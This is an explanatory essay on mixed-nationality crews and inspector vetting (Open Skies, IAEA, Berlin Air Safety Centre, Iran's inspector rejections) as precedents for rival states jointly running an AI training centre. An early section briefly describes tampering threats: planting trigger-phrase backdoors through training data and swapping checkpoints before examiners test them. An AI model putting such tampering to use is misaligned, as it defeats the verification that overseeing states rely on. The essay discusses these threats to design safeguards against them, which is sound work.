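# Mixed-nationality crews and inspection teams as precedents for pairing AI staff from rival states

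## What it means to pair staff from rival states

Mixed-nationality staffing means putting citizens of two or more states at the same post, so that no government has to rely on another's account of what happened there. Treaties and alliances have used it for decades in observation aircraft, nuclear plants and control rooms. Often the states are allies who only occasionally disagree. Rival states, which expect each other to spy or cheat, have tried it less often, but their experience bears most directly on the newer question of whether governments that distrust each other could jointly control the most capable artificial intelligence.

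Suppose the United States, China and several other members run a data centre together in a third country and train one AI model there. Under their charter, a saved copy of the model can leave the building only if an American engineer and a Chinese engineer are both in the room for the transfer. One selects the file, the other checks it against the members' written request, and both sign a log before the copy goes out. No such centre exists, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a related idea, a data centre that every party believes is secure enough not to leak the work it handles. They expect this to be difficult and want development to start early. Staffing the centre from both sides is one way governments might try to convince each other that it is secure.

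### What the two engineers are guarding

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, which engineers call weights. To set the weights, a process called training, computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. Nearly everything the trained model can do is stored in the weights, and the program that runs them is short by comparison, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

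A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Engineers save one at intervals because chips fail, and without a recent copy a failure could wipe out days of work. They also test checkpoints to see how the model is progressing. A training run therefore leaves many copies, and the later ones are usually worth more. Their size does little to protect them, because a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an ordinary shop.

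A member state has two things to fear from another member's staff, and the first is that they will copy the model. A government that copied a late checkpoint would have the product of the whole training run for a fraction of the cost, and could train it further for purposes the members had ruled out. Copying leaves the original in place, so the other members might not notice for a long time.

The other fear is tampering, which may be harder to catch. An engineer could add text to the training data that teaches the model to behave differently when a certain phrase appears, or could swap one checkpoint for another before the members' examiners test it. Nobody could find the tampering by reading through a trillion model weights. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties when one country tests another's AI is making sure the examiners have the correct model. They also assume that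 the people trying to evade the checks work for well-resourced states, and that assumption affects who should stand at the console.

### The two-person rule, and what a second nationality adds

Organisations that handle dangerous or secret material have long guarded against untrustworthy employees by never leaving anyone alone with it. NIST's *two-person control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the official American definition. At least two authorised people must keep the material under continuous surveillance and control. Each must know the security requirements and be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. An engineer typing commands and a guard who watches without understanding them therefore don't meet the definition.

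A looser version requires only two approvals. *NIST SP 800-53*, G5 Cybersecurity's copy of part of NIST's catalogue of security controls, calls this dual authorisation, meaning that a privileged command runs only after two authorised people approve it. The catalogue presents this as a defence against insiders and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people have less chance to collude against their employer. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of waiting for a second approval when an emergency requires an immediate response.

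Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one engineer in a hundred would take a bribe to copy a checkpoint. If two engineers decide independently, both will take it in one case in 10,000, which is why the rule works. But it stops working when something pushes both of them the same way, as a common employer can. If they work for the same government, there is one chance in fifty that it orders the copy, and both obey orders, then the risk is about 2 per cent however carefully the pair was chosen. Pairing two colleagues protects their employer against a mistake or crime by one of them, but it doesn't protect outsiders against the employer.

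If a national of a rival state replaces one of them, an order from either capital reaches only one of the two engineers. The order then succeeds only if the other engineer happens to be corruptible. With the same numbers, its chance of success is one in fifty times one in a hundred, or one in 5,000. This is the whole case for mixing nationalities, and it is strong on paper.

The figure is too optimistic, though, because a government that badly wants the file will have its intelligence service look for a weakness in whichever engineer is there. Rotating staff helps against that, as it does against ordinary collusion. Pairing also does nothing to stop the two governments from making a deal at the expense of the other members, who have no staff present. And it creates a risk that a pair of colleagues does not, because the second person is someone the first person's government would normally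 keep out of the building. The rival's engineer must understand the work to be a useful watcher, and can therefore learn from it and report home.

### Being in the room and having to answer

"Joint control" can mean joint presence or joint accountability. A station, as used here, is any post from which a person can operate, alter, copy or approve something sensitive. Joint presence means that nationals of both sides are at the station when any of these acts takes place. Joint accountability means that the act can be traced to named people on both sides and that someone can be made to answer for it. Joint presence does not guarantee joint accountability.

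Staff from rival states can work side by side and still have no way to settle a dispute, as happened in Cold War Berlin. After the Second World War, the four occupying powers set up the Berlin Air Safety Centre, where American, British, French and Soviet officers dealt with flights over the city and along the three air corridors linking it to western Germany. Time's *Ceiling Unlimited* describes an American officer there filing a plan in the late 1950s for a transport aircraft to fly in at 25,000 feet. The Soviet representative protested, since his side held that Western aircraft must stay below 10,000 feet, and the American shrugged. Both sides saw the plan filed and knew who had filed it, but no one above them could rule on the dispute because the four-power council that governed Germany had stopped functioning years before.

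Joint accountability is also possible without joint presence. Suppose the data centre's charter drops the rule about the room and instead requires electronic approval from one named official in Washington and one in Beijing. The log ties both names to every release, and a panel of the members can question either official and bar them from the job. The weakness is that each official approves only a description of a file on a screen. If the engineer on the spot sends a different file or keeps a second copy, the log will show that both officials honestly approved something other than what happened.

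### Sorting the precedents

How useful a past arrangement is as a precedent depends on whether the states were rivals or allies, and on whether the person from the second state only watched the work or helped do it. Four arrangements recur below.

| Arrangement | Relation between the parties | What the second person does |
|---|---|---|
| Open Skies observation flights | Former adversaries | Watches: people from the state below ride along while the visiting crew runs the cameras |
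| Nuclear inspection | An international body and a wary host state | Watches: inspectors check the host's plants and records |
| NATO's AWACS radar aircraft | Allies | Shares the work in one crew |
| Berlin Air Safety Centre | Rivals | Shares a room, with each power at its own desk |

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), an account from the US agency that carried out the American side of the treaty, calls the participants former military enemies. The treaty came out of a thaw in relations, not the worst of the Cold War. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency travel to a country to check on their host, whereas on an Open Skies flight that uses the visitors' own aircraft, the host's staff monitor the visitors as they carry out the flight.

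None of the four precedents quite matches the case of the two engineers, who come from rival states and share one task. AWACS crews share a task but don't come from rival states. Berlin comes closest, but the officers there processed the same flights without doing one job together. A Western desk handled the requests for its own corridor and passed them to the Soviet desk, which stamped them as permitted and guaranteed safe, permitted without the guarantee, or denied.

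### What to ask of each arrangement

The value of a paired post depended on whether a state could reject a specific person, whether the observer could see enough, whether anyone could stop the work, who kept the record, and what happened when relations between the states worsened.

The natural defence against spies working as engineers is the right to reject individual staff. But a state with something to hide can use the same right to keep out the people who know the subject best. Under the Open Skies Treaty, the visiting state must send its list of names with its notice of the flight, 72 hours ahead.

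NIST's definition sets the standard for how much each person must be able to see. The Open Skies Treaty allowed a monitor for each station that controlled a sensor, in an attempt to meet that standard. It also limited the sharpness of the cameras and required every sensor to be commercially available to all members, so the monitors were not looking at anyone's secret technology. A data centre would lack this advantage, because an engineer who watches a checkpoint being made may well be looking at secret technology.

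Staff may have different degrees of power to stop the work. A person might be able to halt an act, withhold a consent that it needs, or merely object. Air Mobility Command's *The Air Force Can Deliver Anything*, a US Air Force history of the Berlin airlift, records that on 4 May 1948 the Soviet representative at the Air Safety Centre tried to ban all night flying. His Western counterparts rejected the ban, answering that no single power could impose a restriction. In February 1962, the Soviets still had no agreed power to stop flights, but they got a little of what they wanted by making flying look dangerous. They announced that they were reserving parts of the air corridors for their own military traffic. According to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Soviet "Booking" Of Air Space Defied*, an Allied spokesman said that the three Western powers had ignored the warning and kept up normal civil traffic. But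 an American diplomat in Germany reported that four passenger flights had moved to other altitudes, in a cable published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*. He called this an act of self-denial that served the Soviets' purpose.

Records matter most when the two sides disagree about what happened. CIA (1961) reported that in July 1961 the Soviet controller at the centre complained that an American C-47 had crossed an airfield at 100 metres and interfered with flights there, and he asked for corrective action. The US Mission in Berlin then made its own inquiry, so the accused side judged the complaint. The Americans also kept their own records. National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* lists among the Mission's files American logs of every incoming and outgoing flight from 1955 to 1978,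 with notes on anything unusual, and eight feet of "Protest Books" containing the complaints each side sent the other. An American historian can learn a great deal from these files, but a Soviet officer in 1961 had no reason to accept them as proof.

Of the four cases, Berlin is the hardest test of whether joint staffing can survive a breakdown in relations. The Soviet military governor walked out of the four-power council on 20 March 1948, and the blockade of the city followed within months, but his officers stayed at the Air Safety Centre. When Time's *The Troubled Sky* described the centre in 1961, four men still sat at four large desks around the clock, and many Western officers expected the Russian to leave for good one day. He never did, and the centre closed only at the end of 1990, when the Allies' responsibilities in Berlin lapsed.

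This happened because both sides needed the desk, even though they disliked it, and not because their staff were used to working side by side. Western aircraft could use the corridors without Soviet consent. According to Air Mobility Command, the Soviets could have stopped them only by force, at the risk of war with the one country that then had atomic weapons. If the Soviet officer had gone home, the flights would have continued unannounced among Soviet aircraft. A data centre might lack this mutual need, since a government that already holds a recent checkpoint could call its engineer home and lose rather little.

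## Choosing who may serve: named lists and the right to reject

Before an American and a Chinese engineer can work together, each government has to decide whether to accept the particular person the other sends. States already make such decisions about nuclear inspectors and Open Skies crews. Diplomats use "designation" for the approval of a named person to inspect or serve in a particular state, and "de-designation" for the later withdrawal of that approval. The rules take up only a few paragraphs in each agreement, but details such as what happens when a government doesn't answer a letter determine how much power it has over the people who check on it.

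### How a state approves a nuclear inspector

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considered something close to mixed national teams in its first years but never adopted it. IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960) describes a proposal to the Board of Governors, the member states' representatives who oversee the Agency. Both the inspected country and a country that had supplied the nuclear material or equipment could have asked for an inspector of their own choosing on the team. A competing proposal would have let only regular Agency officials inspect. The Board postponed the question. In June 1961, according to IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), it decided that the Director General, the Agency's head, would appoint inspectors as staff once the Board had approved them. Under the rules that took effect with that decision, a state could reject an inspector and send an escort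 with those it accepted, but it had no right to put its own inspector on the team.

Those rules were the forerunner of a model agreement known to diplomats by its document number, INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the Board asked the Director General to use this text as the basis for negotiations with states that had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and had no nuclear weapons. A model binds no state until that state signs an agreement based on it, but states could copy it closely. East Germany's agreement, printed in the country's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), repeats the clause on designating inspectors almost word for word, with the same time limit.

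The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the procedure, which is in paragraph 85 of the model. The Director General writes to the state with the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each official he proposes, and any other details that may be relevant. The state has 30 days from receiving the proposal to say whether it accepts. He may then designate the officials the state has accepted.

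The paragraph has no rule or penalty for a state that misses the 30-day deadline. Because the Director General may designate only people the state has accepted, a government can keep an inspector out by never replying, without putting a refusal on paper. A partial exception covers the inspectors who check plant designs and the state's first declaration of its nuclear material at the start of an agreement. The two sides are supposed to finish designating them within 30 days of the agreement taking effect, and if they can't, the inspectors serve temporarily.

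Paragraph 9 of the model, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes in full, states the principle behind the procedure, that the Agency must get the state's consent to each designation. The state may object when it receives the proposal "or at any other time after a designation has been made", so an inspector it accepted five years ago is no more secure than a new one. Formally, the Director General withdraws the designation at the state's request, but neither paragraph gives him grounds to refuse. After an objection, the Agency must propose somebody else.

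A state that keeps refusing inspectors may have to answer to the Board, but only if the refusals are repeated, they would impede the inspections, and the Director General chooses to refer the matter. A single refusal therefore doesn't qualify, even if it removes the one person who understands a particular plant. The model doesn't define "repeated", and it describes what the Board may do only as "appropriate action".

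That action might be one of those in paragraphs 18 and 19 of the model. Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on a state to take a step that is essential and urgent for verification, even while a formal dispute is under way. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, paragraph 19 lets it use the powers in the Agency's Statute, which include reporting the state to the United Nations Security Council. The state or the Agency could also ask three arbitrators for a binding ruling on a disagreement about how to apply the agreement. Choosing the arbitrators could take two months, and none of these routes puts the rejected inspector back in the plant during the dispute.

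### A later protocol makes silence count as consent

In 1997 the Agency produced a second model, INFCIRC/540, for a protocol that states can add to their existing agreements. Article 11 reverses the default. After the Director General notifies a state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, the designation takes effect unless the state rejects that person within three months of receiving the notice. The notice counts as received seven days after the Agency sends it by registered mail, so a state cannot claim that it never arrived.

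Under the protocol, the state has three times as long to respond but can no longer stall by not replying. The older procedure may well be quicker with a cooperative government. The protocol helps with a slow or evasive one, because the Agency knows from the day it sends the letter when the wait will end.

Article 12 deals with visas, which a state can use as a second veto. INFCIRC/153 requires states to grant them "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline. The protocol gives the state one month from the request, and the visa must last at least a year and allow repeated entry where needed. If the host says nothing, an inspector can expect to have a visa a little over four months after the Agency mails the notice, provided that the Agency requests the visa as soon as the designation takes effect and the host meets its deadline.

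Under the protocol, a state may still reject an official within the three months, and may later ask the Director General to withdraw the designation. The protocol binds only the governments that agree to it. By the end of 2025, according to the NPT Briefing Book, it was in force for 144 states and for Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Twelve more states had signed without bringing it into force, including Iran, which signed in December 2003. The consent-first rule therefore still applies in some of the states where the Agency would most like to end it.

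### Open Skies: a list of up to 400 people

The Open Skies Treaty had members settle most objections to personnel long before anyone planned a flight. Article XIII, Section I, as published in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), requires each state, when it ratifies, to send every other member a list of the people who will carry out its flight duties. The list may hold at most 400 people at any time and must give each person's name, gender, date and place of birth, passport number and function.

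The other states then have 30 days from receiving the list to object to anyone on it, and anyone they don't object to counts as accepted. A state may also withdraw its acceptance later by notifying the listing state. In either case, the person comes off only the list held by the objecting state and can still fly over the others.

States could amend their lists until 30 days after the treaty entered into force and once every six months after that. A state that loses a camera specialist the day after an amendment may wait six months to list a new one and another 30 days for the other side's review. It therefore needs to list reserves in advance, so that when it names people for a particular flight, it can choose replacements the host has already had the chance to reject.

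On a plain reading, the list also covers the flight monitors a state sends aboard when foreigners fly over it, since they too have duties in the conduct of the flight. The visitors could then reject the people assigned to watch them. Nuclear inspectors have no right to reject the escorts a host assigns them, although the escorts must not delay or impede their work.

The treaty's visa rules leave the host little room to block or delay someone it has already accepted. The host must issue either a visa valid for at least 24 months, within 30 days of the person's acceptance, or a visa valid for the length of the person's duties, within one hour of arrival. The two states may agree on another time.

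The three sets of rules compare as follows.

| | INFCIRC/153, paragraphs 9 and 85 | INFCIRC/540, Articles 11 and 12 | Open Skies, Article XIII, Section I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 30 days | Three months | 30 days |
| Effect of silence | No designation | Designation | Acceptance |
| Later objection | At any time | At any time | At any time |
| Reason for objecting | Not required | Not required | Not required |
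| Reach of an objection | The objecting state only | The objecting state only | The objecting state only |
| Replacement | Agency must propose one | As in the state's main agreement | No duty; list changes every six months |
| Complaint about abuse | Director General may refer repeated refusals to the Board | As in the state's main agreement | Any member may raise it in a commission that decides by consensus |
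| Visa | As quickly as possible | Within one month of the request | Within 30 days of acceptance, or an hour of arrival |

In the nuclear system, a state's objection to an inspector applies only in that state, because designation is separate from employment. The 1961 rules already made this distinction, treating designation as assignment to particular tasks and not as recruitment. An inspector whom one country rejects still has a job and may inspect elsewhere. This prevents a hostile government from ending an inspector's career by objecting, but the Agency can still lose an inspector it needed in that country.

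### Can a state reject someone for nationality alone?

Nothing in the three texts forbids a state from rejecting inspectors because of their nationality, and since no state has to give a reason, none would have to admit to doing so. Under INFCIRC/153, the Director General's letter proposing an inspector includes the inspector's nationality. A government that wanted no Americans could turn down each one proposed and still receive inspectors from dozens of other countries. The Board would have a case to consider only if the refusals impeded the inspections.

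An Open Skies list does not state nationality, and the treaty allows flight crew, sensor operators and inspectors to come from any member. But most of the people on an American list would presumably be American. If a host rejected all of them for that reason, the United States could fly only with staff from other members, and the host would be undermining its obligation to accept American flights. The host would struggle to present the rejections as judgements about individuals.

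This difference matters for paired staffing because the IAEA can lose every inspector of one nationality and still have a team, whereas a rule that an American and a Chinese engineer must both be present cannot work if either government may reject the other's nationals because of their nationality. A charter could ban rejection on that ground without making governments explain each decision, since the pattern of decisions would reveal a breach. If a state has accepted none of the twenty engineers its rival has proposed, it is clearly rejecting them for their nationality.

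### Why governments insist on a veto

No government will knowingly let a foreign spy work in a sensitive building. Inspectors see how a plant works, and paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 sets rules on consent and then requires the protection of industrial secrets. If a host believes a particular visitor works for an intelligence service, a promise of confidentiality from the visitor's employer won't reassure it.

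A duty to give reasons would weaken this protection. Suppose an informant in a foreign intelligence service tells a government that a proposed inspector works for that service. Explaining the objection could expose the informant, so the government would have to accept the spy or invent a pretext. Even an honest suspicion may rest on evidence too thin to satisfy a panel. If the panel overruled the host, the host would have to admit an inspector it distrusts and would have an incentive to make the visit useless.

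There is also a practical reason to write the veto down. A state controls its borders, so even without a formal right to object it can probably keep someone out, for example by claiming to have lost the visa application or found a problem with the hotel. A formal objection at least produces a dated letter, and in the nuclear case it obliges the Agency to offer someone else.

### How a veto lets the host choose its examiners

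Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, presents paragraph 85 under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". A host could use this power to reject the inspectors most likely to find a problem, because inspectors' skills are not interchangeable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 200 inspectors available for a country and only 12 of them know its most sensitive kind of plant well. By rejecting those 12, the host would remove only 6 per cent of the list but nearly all of the people who would notice something odd there. Every inspection could still take place on schedule, with two qualified inspectors and a signed form.

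The right to object later makes this selection easier. When an inspector is first proposed, the host knows only a name and a list of qualifications. After several visits, it knows which inspectors ask for awkward measurements. It can then withdraw its consent to them, and their replacements will need time to learn the plant. Inspectors who understand this may also hold back a little to keep their access, although that would be hard to detect from outside.

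Because the host gives no reason, an objection to a real spy looks the same as an objection to a good inspector. The Agency can complain about an objection's effect but has trouble proving the motive behind it. When Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors in September 2023, Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, condemned the decision but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it.

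The argument for having a veto is stronger than the argument against it, given that states kept the veto in all three texts, including the protocol the Agency drew up to strengthen inspection. The argument against it is relevant to what consequences a state should face for using it. At present, a state that objects faces very few consequences in either system, apart from any effect on its relations with the other side.

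### What the softening rules achieve

Large lists help when the people on them can do one another's jobs. If an Open Skies member has twenty trained camera operators on its list, losing two does little harm. But a list can have fewer than the maximum of 400 names, and a long list of pilots doesn't make up for losing the only person who understands the radar. This would be a bigger problem for an AI project, because only a few people in any country may know a large training run well enough to spot tampering in it.

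A ceiling on the number of names also protects the state that has to check them. A government vetting 400 people in 30 days must check more than 13 a day from one member's list alone, and it may not finish. The right to object later makes the rule on silence bearable, since a government that is still unsure about someone on the thirtieth day can let the name through and reconsider. Without that right, a cautious government would probably reject everyone it had not finished checking.

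Treating a government's silence after a deadline as acceptance helps prevent it from blocking nominees through delay or oversight. A reluctant government has to reject them in writing, which lets others count its rejections. The rule doesn't stop a government that is willing to put its rejections in writing.

The duty to propose alternatives is a limited safeguard because it falls on the Agency and not on the state that objected. The state doesn't have to accept the alternative, and nothing in the model requires the Agency to find a person with the same skills. The rule keeps the process moving, but a host can use it to reject the best inspectors one after another until the Agency proposes someone who is only adequate.

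Referral to the Board brings in people who can look at the pattern, but it is slow, and the Board's members are governments with their own quarrels and friendships. In June 2024, about nine months after Iran's withdrawals of September 2023, the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to reverse them (IAEA, 2024). Open Skies members have even less recourse. Any of them can raise a matter in the treaty's consultative commission, but the commission decides by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection, so a state accused of abusing its right to reject people could block any decision about it.

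None of the three texts limits how many people a state may reject. In American jury selection, each side may reject a fixed number of jurors without explanation, after which it must give the judge a reason. A treaty could similarly allow each state a few unexplained rejections a year and send the rest to a confidential panel. A host could then reject an occasional real spy without revealing the secret source that exposed them, but it would run out of unexplained rejections before it could remove everyone in a speciality. Rival states would still have to agree on who sits on the panel, which may be as hard as agreeing on the engineers.

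### Retaliation as a restraint

Open Skies members that wanted their own specialists to keep flying had a reason not to reject the other side's, though Article XIII does not mention it. Each member both submitted a list and reviewed the others' lists, and Article III gave any two members the right to fly over each other an equal number of times. As signed, the treaty obliged the United States to accept up to 42 flights a year, and Russia and Belarus, as a group, to accept the same number. Either side could object at any time, so if Russia had struck fifty Americans from the list, the United States could have struck fifty Russians the same week.

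A state that rejects IAEA inspectors faces no such reply, because it sends no inspectors of its own for the Agency to reject in return. Other governments could retaliate by refusing inspectors from that state, but the Agency would then be short of two inspectors instead of one. Pressure has to come from the Board or from ordinary diplomacy, and it may have little effect on a state already at odds with most of the Board.

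It is hard to tell how well the threat of retaliation worked between Open Skies members, because an objecting state had to notify only the state that had submitted the name. Other members may not have known about an exchange of rejections. Retaliation hurts a government that values its own flights, but each round of rejections also leaves fewer qualified foreigners to fly over its territory. A government that cares more about secrecy than about observing others might therefore see retaliation as a net gain.

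A jointly run AI project would resemble Open Skies in that each government would send engineers and review the other's. The governments could threaten each other in the same way, as long as both cared more about including their own engineers than about excluding the other's.

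## What happened when Iran rejected inspectors

Iran objected to some IAEA inspectors in 2007, 2010 and 2023, and each time its safeguards agreement, which sets the terms of inspection, allowed it to. After the first objection, the Agency said it could carry on as before. After the third, it said its work had suffered badly, although Iran still accepted more than a hundred other inspectors. Since the war of June 2025, inspectors of any nationality have been unable to enter most of Iran's nuclear sites.

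### The objections of 2007 and 2010

In January 2007 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had asked it to withdraw the designation of certain inspectors. The UN Security Council had adopted two resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme the year before, but the IAEA did not say whether they had prompted the request. In *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran*, Fleming (2007) did not give the inspectors' number or nationalities, or the reason for the request, because the IAEA treats such details as confidential between itself and the country concerned. She said the two sides were still discussing the request and the IAEA still had enough inspectors to do its work.

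The Agency saw no harm worth reporting in Iran's rejections as long as enough inspectors remained to cover the planned visits. Because the details were confidential, outsiders couldn't tell whether Iran had removed new inspectors or the ones who knew its plants best.

Iran's next objection covered only two inspectors. The Agency received it by letter on 10 June 2010, a day after the Security Council adopted another resolution against Iran. IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010) gives neither the inspectors' nationality nor Iran's reason. The Agency replied that it had full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality, and that its report of 31 May was "fully accurate". It would hardly have defended that report in a statement about two members of staff unless Iran had complained about what they reported. If so, Iran was using its veto to respond to a finding it disliked. The Agency had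 no power to keep the two inspectors in Iran, even if it stood by the finding.

### The removals of September 2023

By 2023, inspecting Iran had become a more specialised job. Iran was enriching uranium, which means raising the share of U-235, the light form of the metal that sustains a chain reaction. Its plants did this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges linked by pipes into groups called cascades. They had reached 60 per cent U-235. The 2015 nuclear deal had set a limit of 3.67 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. The Agency was also asking Iran to explain uranium particles that inspectors had found at places it had never declared as nuclear sites.

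In March 2023 Iran and the Agency promised each other a "spirit of collaboration", but relations soon worsened again. Iran withdrew its acceptance of one experienced inspector. That September a group of member states complained about such withdrawals, and about Iran's denial of visas to Agency officials, in a joint statement to the Board published by the UK Government.

In the same week, more than 60 states called on Iran to answer the Agency's questions, and Axios' *IAEA* reported that the Western powers were threatening another Board resolution. France, Germany and Britain announced on 14 September that they would keep sanctions on Iran that were due to end the following month, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. Two days later, Iran wrote to Grossi, the Agency's head, to say it was withdrawing the designation of several more inspectors.

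A diplomat in Vienna said Iran had removed every French and German member of the inspection team, which already had no Americans or Britons, Khaleej Times reported. *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, gave the same two nationalities. It also quoted foreign ministry spokesman Nasser Kanaani as saying that the three European governments and the United States had abused the Board for political ends, and that Iran had acted within Article 9 of its agreement.

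Iran didn't have to give a reason, but Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, gave one publicly. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) quotes his reported remark of 4 October that the inspectors came from "three European countries that regularly demonstrated harsh political behaviors". The third country was presumably Britain, which doesn't fit the diplomat's account. Eslami may have been speaking loosely of the three governments that usually act together, or Iran's list of accepted inspectors may still have included Britons who were not on the working team. Either way, he confirmed that Iran had chosen which inspectors to remove by nationality.

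Grossi called this link "extreme and unjustified". A French inspector has no say in what France tells the Board and could do nothing to win back Iran's acceptance.

### How many people Iran removed

The Agency said only that Iran had removed "several" inspectors in September, in addition to the one it had removed shortly before. RFE/RL's *Iran Withdraws Designation Of Three IAEA Nuclear Inspectors* gives the number as three in its headline, but the article itself repeats "several" and gives no source for the figure of three. The number eight in Iran's own account refers to the new inspectors it approved on 30 October, though it is easy to mistake for a count of the removals.

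The length of Iran's list doesn't settle the question either. Under the 2015 deal Iran was to accept between 130 and 150 inspectors, and a table in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) gives September 2023 as the last time the Agency verified this. In November Iran put the number at 119. The gap is at least 11, but people also leave such a list when they retire or change jobs, as Iran's later figures suggest. Iran said it had accepted 14 new inspectors in two batches by February 2024, so the second batch must have been six, yet the list grew by only one between November and June.

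The best-supported count is therefore "several". More usefully, Grossi said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He didn't say how large that group was, so the fraction doesn't give a headcount.

### Each side's case

Grossi conceded Iran's right to object to inspectors but complained that the way Iran had used it directly and severely affected inspections. The inspectors it removed, he said, had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. In a letter to Eslami on 31 October, he warned that the removals risked impeding inspections and asked Iran to take the inspectors back. He cited the Article 9 clause on refusals serious enough to go to the Board.

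Eslami's reply reached Grossi on 15 November. Eslami wrote that Iran was within its rights and that the claim that inspections might suffer "is not compelling and lacks any legal basis". But he said he was exploring ways to address Grossi's request, which left some room for compromise.

Iran's diplomats in Vienna made the fuller case in an explanatory note, which the Agency circulated as IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). They argued that Iran could object to an inspector at any time, and that its objections did not directly or indirectly affect the Agency's ability to inspect. As evidence they cited the 119 inspectors who remained and the eight new ones. They also wrote that Grossi should report facts, not sentiments, and that condemning a state for using a lawful right was itself political. They repeated the argument in June 2024 in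 a second note, which appears in IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). By then they counted 120 inspectors, and they complained that Grossi's report had left out the 14 newcomers.

Iran was right that it could legally reject inspectors, and it could also have done so under the later protocol. But a lawful objection can still impede inspection, so repeated refusals can go to the Board.

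The charge that Western governments used the Board for political ends may also be fair, but it concerns those governments, not the inspectors. When Iran defended the removals in the two notes, it did not accuse any of the inspectors of spying or poor work, the dangers that best justify a veto over individuals. Instead, Iran used the veto to respond to the conduct of the inspectors' governments.

### Expertise matters more than headcount

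The evidence from 2023 suggests that a lawful veto harms inspections by removing expertise. Iran still had 119 accepted inspectors, who kept up their visits. They visited the main enrichment plant at Natanz on 21 October, the Fordow plant on 7 November and the pilot plant at Natanz on 8 November, and recorded which cascades were running and what Iran was feeding into them. Little was wrong by headcount, the measure the Agency had used in 2007.

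A newly trained inspector can count centrifuges and check a cylinder's weight, but it takes more experience to notice that the operator has rearranged the piping since the last visit, or to judge whether an explanation is believable. Earlier in 2023, Iran had to explain particles containing up to 83.7 per cent U-235 at a declared enrichment plant, far above the level it said it was producing. The Agency concluded that the information Iran supplied was "not inconsistent" with its explanation. The reliability of such a conclusion depends on how well the inspectors know how a cascade behaves in practice.

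Rejecting inspectors by nationality probably made the loss of expertise worse. France, Germany, Britain and the United States all have commercial centrifuge plants that enrich uranium, so their nationals have had more chance than most to learn the technology at home. The Agency could look for replacements from other countries with such plants, including the Netherlands and Japan, but the new inspectors would still need time to learn Iran's plants.

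However, the claim that losing the inspectors' expertise did harm rests largely on the word of the Agency, which was a party to the dispute. In November 2023, when the Agency described the effect of the removals, it named no cancelled inspections or missed measurements. Such harm is hard to demonstrate, since an inspector who overlooks something doesn't know there is anything to report.

Iran had already restricted the Agency's work in other ways. It stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021 and, in June 2022, removed the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 deal. With fewer cameras and records, the Agency would have needed its experts more, but the earlier restrictions also make it hard to tell how much of the damage came from losing those experts.

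In 2023, Iran removed a few of the inspectors who were hardest to replace, then pointed to the length of its list of approved inspectors as proof that nothing had changed. The number of inspectors would still matter if a state rejected most of them, because the Agency could not then staff its visits.

### From losing inspectors to losing access

On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, although Iran had not rejected them.

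Iran then made it hard for them to return. Radio Farda (2025) reported that less than a week after the American attack, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi accused Grossi of malicious intent in asking to visit the damaged sites. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. In 2023 the Agency could at least propose inspectors of other nationalities, but that could not resolve an accusation against its own head or get around a law that covered everyone it might send.

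Inspectors regained partial access that autumn. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. By mid-November inspectors had visited some of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026 Iran told the Agency that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the Agency stopped its work again.

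The Agency's reports from autumn 2023 and June 2026 show how much more it lost when it couldn't get in.

| | Autumn 2023, after Iran rejected inspectors | June 2026, after the Agency lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to enrichment plants | All three that were operating | None of the four declared plants |
| Uranium gas enriched up to 60 per cent | About 128 kg, as of 28 October | Estimated at 441 kg on 13 June 2025; present amount and location unknown |
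| Would new inspectors help? | Yes, once they knew the plants | No, unless Iran let them in |

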